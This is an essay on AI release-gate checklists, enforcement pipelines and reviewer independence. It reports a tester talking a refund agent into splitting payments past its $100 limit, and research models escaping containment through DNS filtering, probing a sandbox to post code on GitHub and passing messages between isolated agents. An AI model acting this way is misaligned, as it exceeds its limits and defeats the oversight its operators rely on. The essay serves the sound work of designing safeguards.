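Airlines' early lists depended on the judgement of individual inspectors. According to AviationPros' *Minimum Equipment Lists*, two airlines flying the same model often had different lists, and some airlines complained of favouritism. By the mid-1960s the FAA had taken over, with a master list for each type of large aircraft. An airline's own list may be stricter than the master list but not more lenient. A company with many product teams could likewise keep one central checklist that teams may only tighten.

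The comparison has limits, because an aircraft has a certified design and known parts, and a mechanic can usually tell whether a part works. An AI agent may do the same task correctly 98 times and fail twice, so some items on its checklist also need thresholds.

### The items

The checklist below is for a product whose failure could cost people money or do them comparable harm. Someone other than the owner decides whether the evidence is good enough.

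| Item and question | Acceptable evidence | Result that blocks | Owner | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version: is this what will ship? | Identifiers for the model, prompts, tools and settings that match the test logs | Any mismatch | Engineering lead | Block |
| Uses: what is the system for, and what is off limits? | Written lists of intended and prohibited uses | An intended use that the law or company policy forbids | Product manager | Block |
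| Risk tier: how much harm could a failure do? | Answers to set questions, checked by someone outside the team | No outside check, or a tier that is too low | Product manager | Block |
| Affected people: whom could it harm, including people who never use it? | A written analysis that draws on people from those groups | No analysis, or a reviewer's written conclusion that the harm is unacceptable | User research lead | Judge |
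| Capability and behaviour tests: does it work, and can it do anything dangerous? | Scores on unseen tasks, with sample sizes and test conditions | A missed threshold or a missing test | Evaluation lead | Block |
| Red-team findings: what is still broken? | Every open finding, with its severity and a verdict | An open finding that is critical, high or unrated | Red-team lead | Depends on severity |
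| Safeguards: do the controls hold under attack? | Logs of attacks on each control | A breach of a control that the risk tier requires | Security lead | Block |
| Privacy and security: can data or passwords leak? | A map of where data goes, an access review and leak tests | Personal data reaching the wrong person, or a serious open security hole | Security lead | Block |
| Human oversight and permissions: what can it do alone, and who can stop it? | A list of its tools and permissions, and staffing figures for human review | A permission that no intended use needs, or too few staff to review the cases | Operations lead | Block |
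| User information: do people know what they need to know? | The actual notices, tried out on users | A missing notice, or a reviewer's written conclusion that one misleads | Product manager | Judge |
| Monitoring, incident contact and rollback: will somebody notice a failure and undo it? | Alert settings, a named person on call and the log of a rehearsal | No rehearsal, or one that failed | Operations lead | Block |
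| Legal duties: what does the law require before release? | A lawyer's list of duties, with evidence for each | An unmet duty | Legal counsel | Block |
| Exceptions: has anyone waived a requirement? | Each waiver, with its reasons, conditions and end date | A failed requirement that no valid waiver covers | Product manager | Block |
| Signatures and expiry: who approved this version, and until when? | Names, date and expiry date | Anything missing | Release authority | Block |

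Most of these blocking items concern facts, such as whether somebody rehearsed the rollback, and a sound system won't fail them by bad luck. The checklist is therefore less likely to wrongly stop a sound system than its length suggests. The risk of a chance failure comes mainly from the tests of behaviour, safeguards and privacy, so these need the largest samples.

The checklist should start with the exact version being released, because the other evidence is about that version. Manning's *The Six Level GenAI Governance Framework*, a chapter in a book on AI governance, recommends testing the controls on the final release candidate rather than relying on checks of earlier builds. If the AI system changes between signature and launch, the change should reopen the affected items. Similarly, if a part breaks after an airline has cleared a flight but before take-off, the crew must get it repaired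 or go through the process for deferring the repair.

The checklist should include a check that the model is capable enough for its task, even when nobody suspects the system of being dangerous. Bousetouane's hard blocks for AI agents include having a model that is too weak for its risk tier. This is sensible, because a weak model may be easier to confuse or talk into breaking its rules.

The checklist should treat red-team findings according to their severity. Critical and high findings block the release. A medium finding needs a written judgement that explains why the company can ship with the fault, under what conditions and until when. The team only has to record low findings. The company has to define these levels in advance, because a team close to launch will be tempted to call everything medium. The company could, for example, reserve "medium" for harm that it can fully undo and "low"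 for annoyances, and have someone outside the team assign the ratings. Facts such as running costs and energy use can go in an appendix if the company has set no limits for them.

The approval needs an expiry date because a system can change without the team deciding to change it. Manning mentions vendor updates to the underlying model, new tools and unexpected user behaviour. An approval might therefore last ninety days or until any part of the release candidate changes, whichever comes first.

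### Reviewing a refund agent

Suppose the shop whose support chatbot can now issue refunds checks the chatbot against this list. All details and numbers here are invented. The shop gets 400 refund requests a day, and the chatbot may refund up to $100 per order on its own. Staff must approve anything above that.

The shop set its error limits by working out what the errors would cost. Wrongly paying 2% of requests would mean eight payments a day, or about $280 at an average refund of $35. The shop decided it could afford this, and set the same 2% limit for wrongly refusing valid claims. Without a limit on refusals, the team could meet the limit on payments by making the agent refuse nearly everyone. The shop tested 970 valid claims and 970 invalid ones, and allowed at most 12 errors in each set.

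| Item | First review (invented results) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Identifiers match the test logs | Pass |
| Uses | Refunds on the shop's own orders; no credit offers or legal advice | Pass |
| Risk tier | Medium, because it moves money; a risk manager outside the team agreed | Pass |
| Affected people | Customers with poor English might lose valid claims; the agent refused 3 of 300 such claims, and anyone can ask for a person | Accepted, with written reasons |
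| Capability and behaviour tests | Paid 9 of 970 invalid claims; refused 8 of 970 valid ones | Pass |
| Red-team findings | None critical or high; one medium, four low | Pass, with a condition |
| Safeguards | In 14 of 300 attacks, the agent paid more than $100 on one order without staff approval | **Block** |
| Privacy and security | No leaks of another customer's data in 300 attempts | Pass |
| Human oversight and permissions | Staff will review about 60 refunds a day, at four minutes each; two people have two hours a day for this | Pass |
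| User information | Customers learn that they are talking to an AI system and how to reach a person | Accepted, with written reasons |
| Monitoring, incident contact and rollback | In a rehearsal, the person on call switched the agent off in four minutes | Pass |
| Legal duties | The lawyer found evidence for every duty on the list | Pass |
| Exceptions | None | Pass |
| Signatures and expiry | The release authority did not sign | Waiting |

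The medium finding was that the agent sometimes told customers a refund would arrive in three days when it would take five. The reviewer accepted this on condition that the confirmation email gave the right date and the team fixed the fault within ten days.

The safeguard failure was more serious. The payment software checked that each payment was under $100, but it never added up the payments for an order. The agent's instructions required it to pass larger claims to staff, but in 14 conversations a tester talked it into paying them in parts. One tester got back $450 on a single order in five payments of $90.

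The release authority refused the release, even though twelve of the fourteen items were fine and more than 95% of the attacks had failed. Anyone who discovered the trick could repeat it on every order and share it online. The shop had allowed for eight wrong payments a day and could not estimate how much a popular scam would cost. The release authority wrote down the reason for the refusal, the evidence and what the team had to fix.

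The engineers changed the payment software, which the agent can't modify, so that it adds up all refunds on an order and holds any payment that would take the total above $100 until a staff member approves it. Adding a line to the prompt forbidding split payments would have been the quickest fix, but the team rejected it because testers had already talked the agent out of one instruction.

This made a new release candidate, so the reviewers checked its identifiers and reopened every item that the repair could affect. The testers tried 300 new attacks, and none succeeded, which puts the success rate for attacks of this kind below about 1%, with 95% confidence. They also bypassed the agent and sent 50 split refunds directly to the payment software, which held all of them where it should. The team then repeated the refund tests, because the agent would now receive a new message saying that a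 payment was on hold. The agent made 8 wrong payments and 9 wrong refusals, both within the limit.

While reading the conversations, however, a reviewer noticed that the agent sometimes told customers that a held refund was already on its way. This fault and the wrong arrival date would each have been a medium finding alone, but together they could lead a customer to count on money in three days when nobody had approved the payment. The reviewer withdrew the ten-day allowance and required the team to fix both faults before launch. The team had the payment software write the status and the arrival date into the chat, and the reviewer checked the messages for 50 held refunds.

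The release authority then signed, with conditions. For the first two weeks, the agent would serve only 5% of customers and could pay out no more than $1,500 a day in total. The approval would expire after ninety days. The rollback plan also gained a line about money already paid out, because switching the agent off would not recover it.

### A shorter list for a low-risk feature

A tool that suggests titles for meeting notes doesn't need fourteen items. Cooper describes smaller versions of his own process: XPress for projects of moderate risk, such as improvements to an existing product, and Lite for very small ones, such as a simple customer request. For the title tool, the company could keep the following:

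- the exact version and its intended use;
- the risk tier, checked by someone outside the team;
- a short test for offensive or badly wrong titles;
- a way to switch the tool off, and the name of the person who can do it;
- one signature and an expiry date.

The outside check has to stay, because the tier determines which items the team skips. In this case, the checker should ask who can see the titles. If they appear in a shared calendar, a title such as "Redundancies in the Leeds office" could reveal the subject of a confidential meeting to the whole company. The tool would then need the privacy item too.

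Starting with the full list and removing items for stated reasons is safer than starting with a short list and hoping somebody adds what is missing. A reviewer can check a reason such as "The tool takes no actions, so the permissions item doesn't apply." That reason stops being true as soon as an engineer lets the tool email attendees.

### Comparison with a software project's list

WooCommerce, an open-source program for running online shops, publishes its own release checklist, *Release Readiness and Go/No-Go*, which has two decision points. At the first, a readiness review, the project checks whether the new version would break any extensions, reviews open bug reports, plans how to reverse the release, and prepares the list of changes and known issues. The second is the go/no-go decision, made after the release candidate has run on staging sites for at least 24 hours. An engineer and a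 product representative each record their name and "go", "no-go" or "go with conditions".

Two of its practices are worth copying. First, every open finding gets one of four verdicts, so a reviewer can't just read it and move on: it blocks the release, waits for a small follow-up release, waits for the next full release, or is not a bug. Second, the project works out beforehand which effects of a release can't be undone by reversing it, such as changes to a shop's database. For an AI system, these might include refunds, sent emails or downloaded model weights.

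The list has no items for risk tiers, affected people or legal duties, and it doesn't call for a reviewer from outside the project. The refund agent needs those items, because a customer who is wrongly denied a refund may never learn that the agent made a mistake. Leaving them out may be reasonable for shop software, where a broken checkout page soon brings complaints.

WooCommerce also holds its readiness review on the latest test version, before the release candidate exists, which Manning warns against. The later decision makes up for most of this, because the two owners confirm that the earlier verdicts still hold and note whether any late fix has run on staging. If a fix hasn't run there, the engineer may wait until it has, but the list doesn't require this. For an agent that handles money, an untested late change should block the release.

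The project shortens its process for small follow-up releases by combining the two decision points into one. For an urgent fix, the two owners can decide quickly in a chat channel, but they still have to record the decision.

### A longer list for a frontier model

A checklist for a frontier model needs extra items, some of which apply long before launch. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code of practice, so it shows what such a list could contain, not what any company does. It always covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. The developer would divide each risk into tiers based on what the model can do and set safety measures for each tier.

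The main addition is a deadline for each requirement. If a model might reach a tier for serious cyberattacks, the developer has to protect its weights against most malicious attackers before developing it. If a model can do much of the work of AI researchers, the developer needs a safety case before its own staff use the model, and both a governance board and an outside organisation should approve it. A check just before public launch would be too late, because somebody could already have stolen the weights, or the model could have sabotaged work inside the company.

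Before releasing a model that could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, the developer has to check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced chemistry or biology capabilities, monitor use and filter harmful answers. It also has to verify that red teamers can't find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards, in thousands of hours of testing. It must not release the weights for download.

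The template's measures vary in how easily a release could fail them. Finding a single universal jailbreak is a definite failure. Requiring "best-effort" training to make a model refuse harmful cyber requests is much weaker, and a developer should replace that requirement with a minimum refusal rate on unseen requests while the model is under attack. METR warns that the measures may be insufficient for their tiers and that it hasn't always described how to measure a tier.

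The tiers also go out of date. The cyber tier in the August 2025 template begins when a model can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours, at no more than the expert's cost. OpenAI's Astra, which is rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, has almost certainly passed that point. METR's template calls for at least one tier beyond what the developer's models can already do, so a developer that copied the cyber tier unchanged would now need to add a higher one. Whoever maintains the list should check that it has a higher tier before each new model, since without one a reviewer has no basis for stopping a more dangerous successor.

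The template concentrates on very large harms, so it can't replace the ordinary checklist. If a developer puts its model into a shop's refund agent, the model needs the frontier review and the agent still needs all fourteen items, because a model that passes every test for weapons and cyberattacks can still issue a $450 refund when the limit is $100.

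## Where the gate sits and how software enforces it

Refusing a system can only prevent future harm, so a company has to decide when in the system's life to apply its checklist. It also has to make sure a refused system stays off, largely through its deployment software.

### What each gate can still prevent

| Gate | What a refusal can still prevent | What it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The creation of a dangerous model | Harm from models that already exist |
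| Before staff use | Damage to the company's code, data and internal systems | Theft of the model, or its escape from a test environment |
| Before limited access | Harm to the first outside users | Damage during staff use |
| Before general release | Harm on a large scale, and copies of the weights that nobody can recall | Harm to the first outside users |
| After a change | New harm from the changed version | Harm from the earlier version |

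The earliest gate can prevent the most, but reviewers have the least evidence there because the model doesn't exist yet. They must estimate its behaviour from smaller training runs. OpenAI took this approach in August 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face and early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller ones.

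METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) calls for earlier testing for dangerous capabilities and better forecasts of them before training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers some of the stages before release. OpenAI can't release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal duties, covers internal use in only some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

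Most companies buy their models, so they don't control the first gate. The shop with the refund agent can still set its own first gate, just before the agent handles a real claim. Blocking a later change usually causes little disruption because the old version can keep running, unless the change is an urgent security fix.

### OpenAI's reviews and its halt system

In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews that take place between research and staff use, and again between staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it doesn't yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. Staff use takes the model out of isolation, so before that, reviewers test whether it behaves as intended and how easily monitors can catch it if it doesn't. Some tests look for a specific failure, such as getting around a security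 restriction. Others replay records of real work in Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model would act.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Reviewers also go back over the alerts that monitors raised during staff use. This makes sensible use of the middle stage, because some failures appear only in real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. In one case, the model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox to post code on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests.

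A review between stages can't stop a job that is already running, so OpenAI also needs a way to halt one. In September 2026, a research model in an isolated training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert.

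OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure, including training and evaluation. The system stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the stop acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay exists because that infrastructure stores its last check of whether a job may run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the models' output also stops.

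Release gates should copy both features, with the control placed where every system has to pass and the release blocked if the control breaks down. But the 35 seconds covers only the last step. With the alert and response times from September, a halt could have come as late as 19 minutes after the model's first message to the chatbot, even if the person on duty had decided immediately. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

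### A fixed wait before staff use

One proposal for the gate before staff use is to keep every new model in contained testing for a minimum number of days, say thirty. A fixed wait is hard to argue with, because a manager under pressure can persuade a reviewer after a week that the results look good enough, but can't change how many days have passed. Software can also enforce the rule without anyone's judgement.

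Existing testing periods give a rough idea of a suitable length. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* cites the EU's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three of them on active evaluation. Thirty days is therefore plausible for a substantially new model. However, these periods are for tests before public release, and they don't show that thirty days of testing catches more problems than fifteen.

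The wait has considerable drawbacks. A developer that produces a promising new version every week would soon have several waiting at once, each needing test staff and computers. Safety researchers without an exemption would have to work with older models, and competitors that didn't wait would gain a month.

A model can also go untested for thirty days, so the rule has to require a list of completed tests as well as the wait. Longer testing also leaves more time for something to go wrong during the tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any gate for staff use would have applied. The long-task model's failures were discovered because employees gave it real work, which a longer wait would only have postponed.

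AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding back public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. That supports putting the thirty-day wait before staff use, since otherwise the developer keeps the benefits of a model that outsiders can't examine. It also points to a gap in the proposal, which would let the developer train the model's successor during the wait.

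A fixed wait probably makes sense for a model that is much more capable than the last one, but not for routine updates. A small group of staff should then use the model under close monitoring before everyone gets it. The company also needs to define "testing" strictly, because otherwise engineers will count their ordinary work with the new model as testing.

### From a written rule to a refused deployment

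The software that enforces a release decision can be simple. Most engineering teams already have a pipeline, a series of automatic steps that builds a product, tests it and releases it. Catapang proposes adding a "triple gate" to the pipeline, with a metric gate for performance checks, a governance gate for legal checks and an eco gate for environmental checks. These gates are repeated at each stage of an AI system's life, from data collection to monitoring after launch. The pipeline promotes the new version or rolls it back depending on the results.

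Applied to the refund agent just before launch, with invented limits, the rules might look like this:

```
metric:      wrong payments           at most 12 of 970
metric:      wrong refusals           at most 12 of 970
metric:      successful split refunds 0 of 300
governance:  legal review             signed by counsel
eco:         carbon per 1,000 chats   at most 1 kg
if any result is missing:             block
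```

The pipeline then enforces them in five steps.

1. The company stores the rules in a file that the product team can read but can't change alone. Otherwise an engineer whose agent made 13 wrong payments could raise the limit to 13.
2. The pipeline assembles the release candidate and computes its *hash*, a short string that works as a fingerprint. If anyone edits a single character of the prompt, the hash changes.
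3. The pipeline runs the tests on that candidate and stores the results with the hash. The team doesn't get to supply results from somebody's laptop.
4. The release authority approves the candidate with a digital signature, which nobody can forge without the signer's secret key. The signed record contains the hash, the results, the version of the rules, any conditions and the expiry date.
5. The deployment system computes the hash again from the files it is about to install. It refuses to continue if the hash differs, the signature is missing or invalid, or the approval has expired.

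The record also has to identify the tests. Jarmak ties each verdict to the version of the system, the version of the software that checked it and the environment where the check ran. Without the last two, a pass from an outdated test set looks the same as a pass from the current one. In Jarmak's design, a repaired candidate gets a new identity, so the old verdict stays attached to the version that failed.

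A company that rents its model from a developer can't hash the weights. It can specify a dated version and rerun a small set of tests every day, but it still has to trust the developer not to change the model while keeping the same version name.

There is a good argument for gates at earlier stages too. If a reviewer discovers just before launch that the training data leaves out a group of customers, the team may have to start again.

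### What software can decide and what needs a person

Software is good at comparing scores with limits, matching identifiers, checking dates and detecting missing documents. It can also rerun every attack that has worked against the product, a task people would find tedious and eventually skip.

People have to decide whether the tests resemble real use, how severe a new finding is and whether a remaining harm is acceptable. They also have to invent attacks that nobody has tried. At the governance gate, therefore, a lawyer decides whether the refund agent complies with the law, and the software confirms that the lawyer signed off on this exact version. If the company checks only for the signature, a release can pass without a real legal review.

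A pipeline can run the full test set overnight on every reworded prompt, which makes it practical to retest after small changes. For a low-risk product such as the meeting-title tool, the release authority could approve a class of changes in advance, such as new wording with no new tools or data, and let the pipeline release those that pass. A person should probably still look at any change to the refund agent's instructions about money.

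### The precedent from software security

Microsoft combined rules and human review in a similar way long before it had to manage AI agents. After computer worms spread through its products in 2001, the company made security a priority, and in 2004 it began requiring the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) for most of its software. The SDL assigns security work to each phase of a project, including a final security review at the end.

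Early in the project, the product team and a security adviser agree on a severity bar, which Microsoft calls a "bug bar". It defines severity levels and specifies which vulnerabilities the team must fix before release. A team might agree, for example, to ship with no known vulnerability rated "critical" or "important". The team can make the bar stricter later but may not relax it as the release date approaches.

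At the final review, the adviser compares the evidence from the whole project with the bar. The product can pass, or pass with exceptions that the team has to correct in the next release. If the team and the adviser can't agree, the adviser withholds approval, and the team has to fix the problem or take the dispute to senior executives. Microsoft didn't intend the review as a chance to catch up on skipped security work.

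Microsoft counted 66 known vulnerabilities in Windows Vista in its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP. Vista was the first version of Windows to go through the full SDL, but it also differed from XP in many other ways, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the SDL. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the final review.

The severity bar works well for faults in AI products that resemble ordinary bugs, such as the payment software's failure to add up refunds. It is harder to apply to a tendency, such as giving misleading reports in 3% of tasks. Engineers can't point to a faulty line of code, and a fix may make something else worse.

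### How a release gets around the gate

A gate in the pipeline works only if there is no other way into production. An engineer with an administrator's password might upload a new version directly, or a second team might connect the refund agent to its own app. OpenAI's breaches show how easily people overlook such routes. According to 日本時事新聞, in July the models reached the internet through an internal service that stored software packages, and also used it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. The main precaution for a release gate is to give only the deployment system the credentials to change what customers use. The company can also check each day that the hashes of everything running match the list of approvals.

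Prompts often escape review because teams don't think of them as software. If the refund agent's instructions sit in a database that the support manager can edit, a new sentence such as "be generous with loyal customers" goes live untested. The agent should load only instructions whose hash appears in the signed record. Documents the agent looks up, such as the returns policy, are harder to handle because they change often and may influence its decisions just as much. The shop could let staff correct a shipping date freely but require a retest when they change who qualifies for a refund.

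Sometimes the team gets approval for one version and ships another, usually with good intentions. Testing finishes on Thursday, an engineer fixes a small bug on Friday, and everybody assumes the approval still applies. The hash comparison in step five prevents this if it runs at the moment of installation. If the pipeline checks the files in the morning and installs them in the afternoon, someone can replace them in between.

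### Testing a gate without causing harm

A gate that nobody has tested may fail the first time it matters, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did. The safest place to test one is a copy of the production system with no customers, real data or connection to the payment network. The testers don't need a dangerous AI system either. They can use a harmless chatbot and give it paperwork that should make the gate refuse it:

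- no signature;
- an approval that expired yesterday;
- one word of the prompt changed after the signature;
- 13 wrong payments where the limit is 12;
- no test results, because the testers have switched off the test server;
- a direct upload that avoids the pipeline.

The testers should also submit a chatbot that meets every requirement, because a gate that refuses everything would pass all six trials. After each refusal, they have to check that the chatbot isn't running, because the software could display "release blocked" without stopping the release.

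Past incidents also make good tests. OpenAI replayed earlier problem cases from its long-task model to see whether new safeguards would catch them. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research environment. Continual testing is better than a yearly exercise because the environment keeps changing. A smaller company can repeat its trials whenever it changes the pipeline, and at least every few months.

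The copy may differ from the real system, so the company also needs to test carefully in production. It can install the harmless chatbot where only the testers can reach it, withdraw its approval, and time how long the chatbot takes to stop answering.

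## Who decides and who can refuse

Deployment software can require a signature before a release, but the person who decides whether to sign may have a manager who wants the product released quickly. A company therefore has to decide who can refuse a release and who can overrule a refusal.

### Five powers

When a company says that a team "signs off" or "oversees" its releases, the team may have any of five powers:

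1. It can advise, giving an opinion that the decision-maker is free to ignore.
2. It can demand evidence before anyone decides.
3. It can delay the release for a fixed time or until the team has met a condition.
4. It can veto the release.
5. It can overrule somebody else's veto.

Suppose a tester finds that the shop's refund agent will pay a large claim in several small parts. If she can only advise, she can write a memo, which the team can ignore. If she can demand evidence, the team has to run 300 attacks and show her the results. If she can delay the launch, she can hold it for a week, and if she has a veto, she can block it until the engineers have fixed the agent. If the head of sales can overrule her, the agent may go live anyway.

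In practice, a reviewer who can demand evidence can often delay a release too, provided the release waits for the answer. At OpenAI, a Safety and Security Committee of the controlling nonprofit's board reviews the company's safety decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that "many other times" its requests for information had ended up delaying a model.

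A reviewer who can delay a release until satisfied effectively has a veto, but if the delay expires automatically after two weeks, the reviewer is closer to an adviser, because a determined team can wait it out.

Somebody can overrule almost any veto, since the board or the owners ultimately control the company. The veto's strength depends on who can overrule it and how hard it is for them to do so. If the product's own director can do it with a short email, the reviewer is little more than an adviser. Most directors will prefer to fix the product if only the chief executive can overrule the reviewer, and must do so in writing with a copy to the board.

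The power to reverse a decision can also be used either to block a release or to allow one, and company policies often use the same word for both. A board that overturns an approval adds a second chance to stop a bad release, while a chief executive who overturns a refusal lets a release go ahead after the first check has stopped it.

### What makes a reviewer independent

Reviewers are independent to the extent that saying no costs them nothing personally. Five features of the job largely determine this.

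The most obvious influence on a reviewer's independence is the reporting line. A reviewer who works for the head of the product has to refuse their own boss to block a release. The budget matters nearly as much, because a product director who pays for the tests can cut the ones that find problems. Pay can undermine an independent reporting line and budget, because a reviewer whose bonus depends on the product's revenue loses money by delaying the release, even if they report to somebody else.

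To protect its chief reviewer's job after a refusal, a company could require the board's consent before anyone dismisses or demotes the reviewer. Access to the board lets the reviewer report bad news that the chief executive doesn't want to hear, but only if the reviewer can ask for a meeting without the chief executive's permission.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its most capable models, gives its members little job protection. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms. OpenAI wants a mix of continuity and fresh perspectives, which is a fair reason for short terms. But a member who recommends against a launch may need the same leaders to reappoint them a few months later.

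One drawback of independence is that reviewers who share no managers, offices or projects with the engineers will know less about the product. That is one reason to let developers do some of the testing themselves, as the bank regulators did.

### Evidence from NASA, Boeing and the banks

The best-known argument for independent reviewers comes from the investigation into the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, reporting that August, blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money, and the programme was under pressure to keep to its schedule.

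The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. The manager responsible for keeping to the schedule would no longer also decide whether a waiver was safe.

The investigators had unusually good access to documents and witnesses, so their account of what went wrong deserves weight. The evidence for their remedy is weaker. They drew on organisations with strong safety records, such as the US Navy's submarine safety programme, but those organisations differ from NASA in many other ways.

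Reviewers with formal authority can still feel pressured when they work for the company they are checking, as happened at Boeing. The FAA lets some Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a US House committee investigated. Its September 2020 report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding certification staff perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When the FAA questioned a small sample of these employees in 2021, about a third described similar problems.

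These surveys record what people felt, so they can't show how many unsafe designs were approved because of pressure. They also don't include a comparison with reviewers who worked elsewhere, and government inspectors can feel pressure too. The 29% is perhaps the more useful figure for an AI company. It suggests that a reporting channel will miss cases if the people who need it are afraid to use it, so a lack of complaints from reviewers is weak evidence that nobody is pressuring them.

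Of the three cases, only banking has a statistical comparison. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at about seventy large US bank holding companies. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

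Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better shareholder returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, a measure of how much a bank's shares lose on their worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

Cautious banks may both hire strong risk officers and avoid bad loans, in which case the officers may deserve little of the credit. The researchers tried to adjust for such differences statistically, but they couldn't assign risk officers to banks at random. The index also combines pay, rank and board activity, so it can't isolate the effect of a veto. Still, the study measures outcomes that banks care about, and it gives some reason to doubt that strong risk control must come at shareholders' expense.

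All three cases point towards reviewers with their own standing and money, though none of them involves AI.

### Six ways to arrange the decision

The simplest arrangement is for the product team to certify its own product. The team knows the product best and can decide in an afternoon, which suits a tool that suggests meeting titles. Self-certification fails when the team has a strong reason to ship and the harm falls on other people. Even for the meeting-title tool, someone outside the team must check the risk tier.

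A central responsible AI office sees many products, so it can apply the same standard to each and recognise faults it has seen before. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI takes this central role in reviewing what the company calls *sensitive uses*. A team must report a system if its use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights. Specialist reviewers then examine the case and set conditions, and senior staff handle the hardest cases. In an early case, Microsoft declined to supply a Californian police force with real-time facial recognition for body cameras and patrol cars.

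Microsoft's 2024 transparency report counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. According to its 2025 report, 77% of the previous year's cases involved generative AI. These numbers show that teams use the process and that its workload has shifted. The number of refusals, and how many were later overruled, would be a better guide to the office's power.

A central office can also become remote from the work. This problem was central to OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team but says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split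 up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Either structure is defensible. As The Next Web points out, a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and specialists who sit with the engineers may notice problems sooner. But dividing the work may leave no single team able to see how a model's cyber skills combine with its other abilities. Where the specialists sit probably matters less than who can promote or dismiss them. If they do answer to the head of safety, they can work beside the engineers every day and keep some independence.

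A cross-functional committee includes people from law, security, research and product, who tend to notice different faults. Its voting rule strongly affects which releases it blocks. Suppose seven members each have a 50% chance of spotting a given serious fault and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound release, all independently. If one objection is enough to block, the committee catches the fault 99% of the time but also blocks 30% of sound releases. If blocking requires a majority, the committee almost never blocks a sound release but misses the fault half the time.

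Real members talk to each other, so the true figures would differ. A reasonable compromise is to let any member delay a release until the others answer the objection in writing, but require more votes for a lasting refusal. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs use the stricter rule, under which any one senior reviewer can veto a run. Another weakness of committees is that no member feels personally responsible for a bad approval.

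When a named officer decides, everyone knows whom to ask, and the officer can't later claim that the committee decided. However, the company then has only one person to pressure, outrank or replace, so the officer needs more job protection than a committee member does. The officer also needs a deputy, since otherwise releases would either stop or go ahead unchecked whenever the officer was away.

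The chief executive has the authority to stop anything and can weigh a delay against the company's other interests. But they also answer for revenue and have made promises about launch dates. They seldom have time to read test logs, so their decision will depend heavily on someone else's summary. This makes the chief executive better suited to hearing appeals than to making first decisions.

A board committee can overrule the chief executive, which nobody inside management can do. But its members are usually part-time and mostly see what management shows them. They could properly review four major models a year, but not four hundred prompt changes.

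In a workable arrangement for the refund agent, the product manager gathers the evidence, a risk manager outside the team holds the veto, and only the chief executive can overrule it, in writing. The board sees a list of overruled vetoes every quarter. In a company with twelve employees, the finance director could act as the risk manager, as long as their bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

### The arrangements at five developers

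Frontier model developers commonly promise some internal and external oversight, and METR lists accountability among the common elements of their safety policies. But the policies differ in how clearly they assign the final decision. The table shows the arrangements in documents the five companies published in 2025. "General powers" means ordinary authority over the company, and is used when the policy gives nobody a specific power to overrule a release decision.

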